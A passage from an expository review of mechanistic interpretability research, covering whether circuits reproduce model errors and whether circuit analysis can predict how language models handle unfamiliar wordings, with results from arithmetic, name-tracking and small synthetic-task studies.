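A circuit can miss most of a model's errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether circuits reproduce a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. On the task with two names, GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name in about 0.9% of prompts. Four circuits, including the one with 26 heads, agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Since there are only two candidate names, the circuits gave the correct answer whenever they disagreed with the model's wrong one, which means they had left out whatever was misleading the model on those prompts.

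Circuits may agree with the model less often on its errors than on its correct answers because errors are close calls, which any small difference between circuit and model can reverse. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that had equally narrow leads. This removed much of the gap in agreement in some of their tests on science questions, but on the task with two names a gap remained for every circuit. Giving errors half of the weight in the search for a circuit raised one method's agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered its agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

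Restoring parts that the 26-head circuit had omitted was more successful. On 26,000 new prompts, of which GPT-2 got 225 wrong, adding 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence raised the share of errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

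The added heads carry information about the object that changes hands. Zhang and colleagues replaced the information these heads had gathered about the object with information about a snack. This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 errors that the longer circuit newly reproduced. The object apparently interferes with the heads that should steer the model away from the giver's name. In this case, circuit analysis explained how an irrelevant word causes errors, but only after the researchers included the errors in the search.

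A circuit can reproduce a model's errors about as often as its correct answers. In a small model that predicts argument names in descriptions of computer programs, one circuit matched 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. The model was wrong on about a third of the prompts, so errors had more influence on which parts the search kept than they would have had in a more accurate model.

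Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state the general limit in terms of causal inference. If removing a circuit changes the model's behaviour, that supports a claim about that intervention on the prompts tested. It does not establish that the circuit is the only source of the behaviour, or that the effect will carry over to other prompts. In their example, researchers make a model refuse requests by changing its internal state. The researchers can conclude that the change works under the tested conditions, but not that it will work against a new attempt to bypass the model's safeguards.

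### Whether local explanations are enough

Some critics think these difficulties make the whole approach unworkable. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking every molecule. They argue that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out nearly everything. They expect it to miss the unusual, often dangerous cases that no simple rule covers. They cite the Chinchilla study, in which months of work produced a partial explanation that worked less well when the format changed slightly. They would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons.

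The GPT-2 errors support their point about unusual cases, since the 26-head circuit failed to reproduce most errors of a type that affects fewer than one prompt in a hundred. Zhang and colleagues then recovered three-quarters of those errors, but they had to add 63 combinations of head and position to the explanation of a task that most people would regard as trivial.

Defenders of circuit analysis can accept that no short explanation covers everything a model does. They argue that an explanation is useful if it states which inputs it covers and has been checked thoroughly on them. If researchers can change a few components and remove a failure on all those inputs without affecting other behaviour on them, they have explained enough to fix the problem. The explanation doesn't have to be unique, since a search for counterexamples should reveal any other route to the same wrong answer. Méloux,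 Dirupo and colleagues likewise want to judge explanations by how well they help people predict and control a system.

This standard is realistic for small ranges. Moghadasi and Ghaderi drew their prompts from 29 names, eight objects, eight places and four templates, which allow 29 × 28 × 8 × 8 × 4 = 207,872 different sentences. Their laptop processed 300 prompts in about ten minutes, so it could process all 207,872 in about five days. They could then test on every sentence, instead of a sample, whether a change fixes the failures with "the keys" without harming performance on any other sentence.

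However, that check would not cover a fifth template, and users do not choose their words from a list. An explanation limited to certain prompts can account for a known failure and may lead to a repair. To predict whether an untried wording will succeed, researchers need evidence that the model handles it in the same way as the tested wordings.

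## Predicting success on new wordings from circuits

A circuit may help to predict a failure even if it doesn't explain it. Suppose a model uses certain neurons to add numbers written in digits, and those neurons contribute little when the same sum is written in words. A tester would then have reason to distrust the answer, even without knowing what the model did instead.

A tester who has the new wording but no answer key can run the model on it, inspect its internal activity and judge whether the answer is likely to be right. Forecasting how a model will do on new wordings after studying it only on familiar ones is harder. Most research so far has attempted the first task.

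### Sums in digits and in words

The arithmetic comparison by de Varda and colleagues is the most direct test. They wrote 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in numerals, English, Spanish and Italian. Each problem had two or three numbers of two or three digits. They tested thirteen models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

To find the neurons that matter, they paired each sum with a version that has plus and minus exchanged, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They recorded the model's own answers to both, ŷ and ŷ′, and measured how strongly the model prefers ŷ when it reads an input z:

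m(z) = log P(ŷ | z) − log P(ŷ′ | z)

Attribution patching then estimated how much each MLP neuron, at the last position before the answer, contributes to the change in this preference between the two versions. The top 1% of neurons for sums written in digits make up the digit circuit. De Varda and colleagues based the scores on the model's own answers, right or wrong, because scores based on the correct answer would pick out neurons that could produce it rather than those that produce the answer the model gives.

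Whole formats were compared by their overlap with the digit circuit, which is the Jaccard index between the circuit and a format's top 1% of neurons. A single sum was measured by its loading, the total attribution score of the neurons in the digit circuit.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models | Models in which correct sums had significantly higher loading |
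|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 | 12 of 13 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 | 11 of 13 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) | 9 of 13 |

An index of 0.145 means that the English and digit circuits share about a quarter of their neurons, whereas two random sets, each containing 1% of the neurons, would share about 1% of theirs. Models with more overlap were better at sums in English, with a correlation of 0.75, but with only thirteen models the 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.92. Larger models might also simply have both more overlap and better arithmetic. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, report a similar link for 48 image classifiers, where a score for how stable circuits are across picture styles had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on new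 styles.

The results for single sums are more convincing because they compare sums within one model and one format. The typical correlation between loading and correctness in English was 0.38, so loading accounted for roughly 14% of the variation in correctness. Some of this correlation may reflect difficulty, since a sum of three three-digit numbers could engage the circuit less and also be harder to get right.

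### When the circuit is missing

When a worded sum barely engaged the digit circuit, the models almost always got it wrong. When it engaged the circuit more, they were more likely to get it right, but the outcome was also less certain. A tester can therefore predict failure from low engagement more confidently than success from high engagement.

Part of this asymmetry arises because the models failed so often. A tester who predicted failure on every Italian sum would be right about 93% of the time for the median model. A yes–no outcome is also most uncertain at 50%, so uncertainty must increase as accuracy rises from 0% towards 50%.

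To separate the circuit's role from the low accuracy, de Varda and colleagues used sets of 2,000 sums on which Llama 3.1 8B was right 80% of the time in every format. Loading on the digit circuit still correlated with correctness in the three languages (0.30 to 0.38). The link therefore doesn't depend on frequent failure, although these figures don't show whether the asymmetry also holds at this accuracy.

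In the balanced sets, a circuit found in any of the four formats, not just digits, predicted success in all the others, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.53. But when de Varda and colleagues built the digit circuit only from sums that the model got wrong, the correlations with success on sums written in words fell to between −0.05 and 0.11, so the reference circuit has to come from problems that the model can mostly solve.

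They also used activation patching to check that the neurons affect the answer, copying the digit circuit's values from the original sum into the version with the signs exchanged. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, this restored more of the original preference on sums that the model had answered correctly. Random neurons predicted success much less well.

Answer entropy, a much simpler signal, predicts correctness about as well as loading or better. It measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens just before it answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, loading accounted for 11.0% of the variance in correctness in English and entropy for 11.9%. In Spanish the figures were 5.3% and 20.4%, and in Italian 6.0% and 11.1%. Loading did at least as well as two classifiers trained on sums in digits to recognise success from the model's internal state, and it added some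 information that entropy lacked. For a tester who only wants a warning, entropy is still the better starting point because it requires no search for a circuit.

De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why the method works or when it should stop working. They have not identified the procedure that the neurons carry out. The method also leaves out sums for which the model gave the same answer with plus and with minus. At least one of those answers must be wrong, so the analysis excludes some of the most obvious failures.

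### Checking an intermediate value

When researchers know more about the mechanism, they can check whether the model has computed a particular intermediate value. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) did this for five tasks in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly with the chat version of Llama 3 8B. One task was naming who receives the drink, where the model must track whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence.

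Huang and colleagues located the part of the internal state that holds this value. For a new prompt, they copied that part into several other prompts that the model was known to solve. If the new prompt's value is "second", the model should give the second name in each of those prompts. When it did reliably, they predicted that its answer to the new prompt was right.

Changing the language of the names lowered the model's accuracy on this task from 98% to 83%. Given one right and one wrong answer, the method would identify the right one 99.7% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the model's own confidence. The method performed best in eight of ten such tests, which included typos, reworded templates and irrelevant text.

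The method's advantage over confidence was smaller where researchers understood less of the mechanism. For MMLU, the known mechanism concerns only the multiple-choice format that the questions share. When distracting text was added to these questions, the method scored 81.0% and confidence 77.0%. On one test with longer prompts, confidence did better, scoring 93.1% against the method's 86.0%.

Huang and colleagues deliberately chose changes that lowered accuracy, and half the answers in each test set were wrong. In ordinary use, where most answers might be right, even a good detector could produce many false alarms. If 5% of answers are wrong and a detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the right ones, about two-thirds of its warnings will be false.

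### Circuit stability

Instead of judging one answer at a time, Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, asks whether a model uses similar circuits across a whole task. Sun divides the task into subtasks, such as sums with different numbers of digits, and gives each connection e in the model a score for each subtask s:

c_s(e) = average of [error without e − error with e]

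The scores rank the connections by importance. Sun compares two subtasks by the correlation K between their rankings, which is 1 if they are identical. A model's stability is the average of K over pairs of subtasks drawn at random, in proportion to how often each occurs. A model is ε-stable if this average exceeds a chosen threshold ε for every way of dividing the task under consideration.

Suppose a task has two equally common subtasks whose rankings have a correlation of 0.4. Half of the random pairs contain the same subtask twice, for which K is 1, so stability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. If the second subtask makes up only 10% of the task, stability rises to 0.89. Sun intends rare subtasks to count for little, but this makes the average a poor warning about unusual wordings, because a model could process a rare wording in a completely different way and still look stable.

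Comparing particular subtasks avoids this problem. Sun tested Gemma 2 2B on addition with numbers of one to eight digits, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. The circuits for these combinations formed about five groups at a threshold of 0.6. Sums with the longer number first mostly fell into a different group from sums with the longer number second, although the order doesn't change the total. Accuracy also differed between the two orders, sometimes by more than 20 points. The number of groups depends on the threshold (at 0.4 there is only one), but a plot of the circuits without a threshold showed similar clusters.

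A change of circuit does not always come with a drop in accuracy, as tests on logical expressions show. Adding brackets to "not True" does not change its value, yet phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, used significantly different circuits for such expressions with and without brackets. Its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added them. Brackets can change the value of an expression that contains "and", since "not (False and False)" is true but "(not False) and False" is false. Phi-1.5 also used different circuits for these expressions with and without brackets, but its accuracy hardly changed.

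Sun concludes that circuits should stay the same under changes that don't affect the answer and differ under changes that do. That is reasonable, but the circuits differed in both cases and the model failed in only one. A tester who knew only that the circuits differed could not have told in which case the model failed.

Chain of thought appeared to make circuits more stable. Sun tested whether Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B could judge the plausibility of statements about sport, such as one saying that a footballer had scored a touchdown. Both accuracy and circuit stability rose when the models wrote out their reasoning. Sun argues that this is because reasoning breaks a problem into steps for which the model can reuse the same components.

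The evidence for that explanation is weak because Sun divided the statements at random instead of by the kind of reasoning they needed. The result therefore shows that circuits varied less between random samples of statements, as Sun acknowledges. A longer reply also has more tokens to average over, which could make the estimates steadier even if the reasoning were no more consistent.

### Reusable parts in small models

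Experiments on small models suggest why shared components might correlate with success. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, b + 19". The sums wrap around after 58, so 50 + 20 gives 11.

In the first layer, each number in an assignment receives the name of the variable before it, and the equals sign receives the two items to be added. In the second layer, the equals sign uses the variable's name to find the matching number. The final MLP block then adds the two numbers. It receives nearly the same vector whether the prompt contains the numbers themselves or variables that stand for them. When Exoo and colleagues gave this part of the network the two numbers directly, it added 99.94% of all pairs correctly.

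The model could also combine these abilities in new ways. Exoo and colleagues left about 30% of the number pairs out of training in every form, with and without variables, and the finished model got 99.4% of them right. It scored 99.6% on sums with variables in positions where it had not seen them before.

Partway through training, however, the same model had a compositional failure. It could add and look up variables, but it failed when the variable b came second, an arrangement missing from the training data. The MLP block could already add the numbers, but the attention heads did not fetch the value of b. Further training corrected this. In another run, the model instead took longer to learn to handle the variable k when it came first.

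This may explain the asymmetry in the worded sums. A model needs its addition neurons to get the answer, but they don't help if earlier layers pass them the wrong numbers. De Varda and colleagues did not trace the inputs to the neurons they studied, so this explanation is untested in the larger models.

A reusable mechanism can also depend on a superficial feature. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) studied a small transformer trained on invented languages like those of Lake and Baroni. In one example, B means blue, D means pink, and "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". The model has to work out what S does and apply it to new words.

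Tang and colleagues found that some attention heads record which position each colour in the example came from, here third, first, third. Other heads record the positions of the words in the new question. If A means red and B means blue, then in the question "A S B" red is first and blue is third. A final head matches the two sets of positions and outputs "blue red blue". This works for any rearrangement, and the model answered 94% of new problems correctly.

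But moving the function word to the front, from "A S B" to "S A B", reduced the model's performance to chance. Its mechanism depends on the function word coming second, as it always did in training. In this case the circuit shows which wording will fail and why, which a low loading score cannot do.

When Tang and colleagues swapped the position information of two words inside this small circuit, accuracy fell only to 76%, because other heads in the model performed a similar function. They found a similar mechanism in a second small model, but left open whether large language models contain one.

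### Shared neurons without shared abilities

Even in a small model, the overlap between two circuits can be a misleading guide to whether one can do the other's task. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols and found a circuit for each of ten operations. The operation "reverse" turns the string around, and "swap" exchanges its first and last symbols. Their circuits had a Jaccard index, a measure of overlap, of 0.42, one of the highest in the study, yet the reverse circuit performed only 1% of swaps correctly. The circuit for "repeat", which writes the string twice, had an index of only 0.27 with the circuit for "copy" but copied correctly 90% of the time.

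The relationship between repeating and copying is one-way. The copy circuit could not repeat a string at all, even though copying the string twice in a row would repeat it. A symmetric index can't show which circuit contains what the other needs.

Mondorf and colleagues also merged circuits. On the "echo" task, which copies a string and then writes its last symbol again, the repeat circuit was right 6% of the time, the reverse circuit was never right, and the merged circuit was right 78% of the time. This suggests that some parts can work together in new combinations, but the full model could already echo perfectly, so merging may have just restored components that the model used for echo. The merged circuit also lost most of the reverse circuit's ability to reverse strings, getting only 10% right.

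These small models differ from commercial ones in ways that affect prediction. Their designers controlled every training example and could withhold particular combinations, whereas a large model may already have seen the supposedly new wording or memorised the answer. In two-hop recall, for instance, some answers show no trace of the intermediate step. The small models also learned a narrow family of tasks. Exoo and colleagues removed parts of the standard architecture to make their model easier to analyse, and it processed numbers and variables almost identically. By contrast, the digit and English circuits of the large models shared only about a quarter of their neurons.

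### Forecasts from familiar inputs

Researchers can use a component to predict how a model will generalise even if the component works against that behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so a model could learn either to count brackets or to check their nesting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. Their answers on strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers but are not properly nested, showed which rule each had learned.

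Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that distinguish positions where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. Models with heads that did this on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to the new ones. The researchers then made every head spread its attention evenly, which removed the distinction. Accuracy on the new strings fell in models with one type of nesting head, as one would expect if the heads implemented the rule, but rose in models with another type. The second type indicated that a model had learned about nesting, but it interfered with the model's use of the rule.

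The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). A component that seems unimportant on the original wording may therefore matter on a new one. However, to learn which heads were informative, Li and colleagues needed many models whose behaviour on the new strings they could observe, and a developer with one large model doesn't have these.

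A warning that a model may get a sum wrong can be useful even if the cause is unknown. Software could send the sum to a calculator, or rewrite it in digits and ask the model again. But a developer can't tell from the warning alone what to repair, or whether the next wording will fail in the same way.

A competition is testing such forecasts on stronger models. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem that a reasoning model has solved, and must predict whether the model will fail most altered versions of it. They may use the model's internal activations and its output probabilities. In early trials with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a classifier using the internal state at the end of the problem was right 58.4% of the time (± 7.5 points), and one using the model's uncertainty while it reasoned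 was right 69.2% of the time (± 10.1 points). Guessing would score 50%. The organisers scheduled the final results for December 2026.
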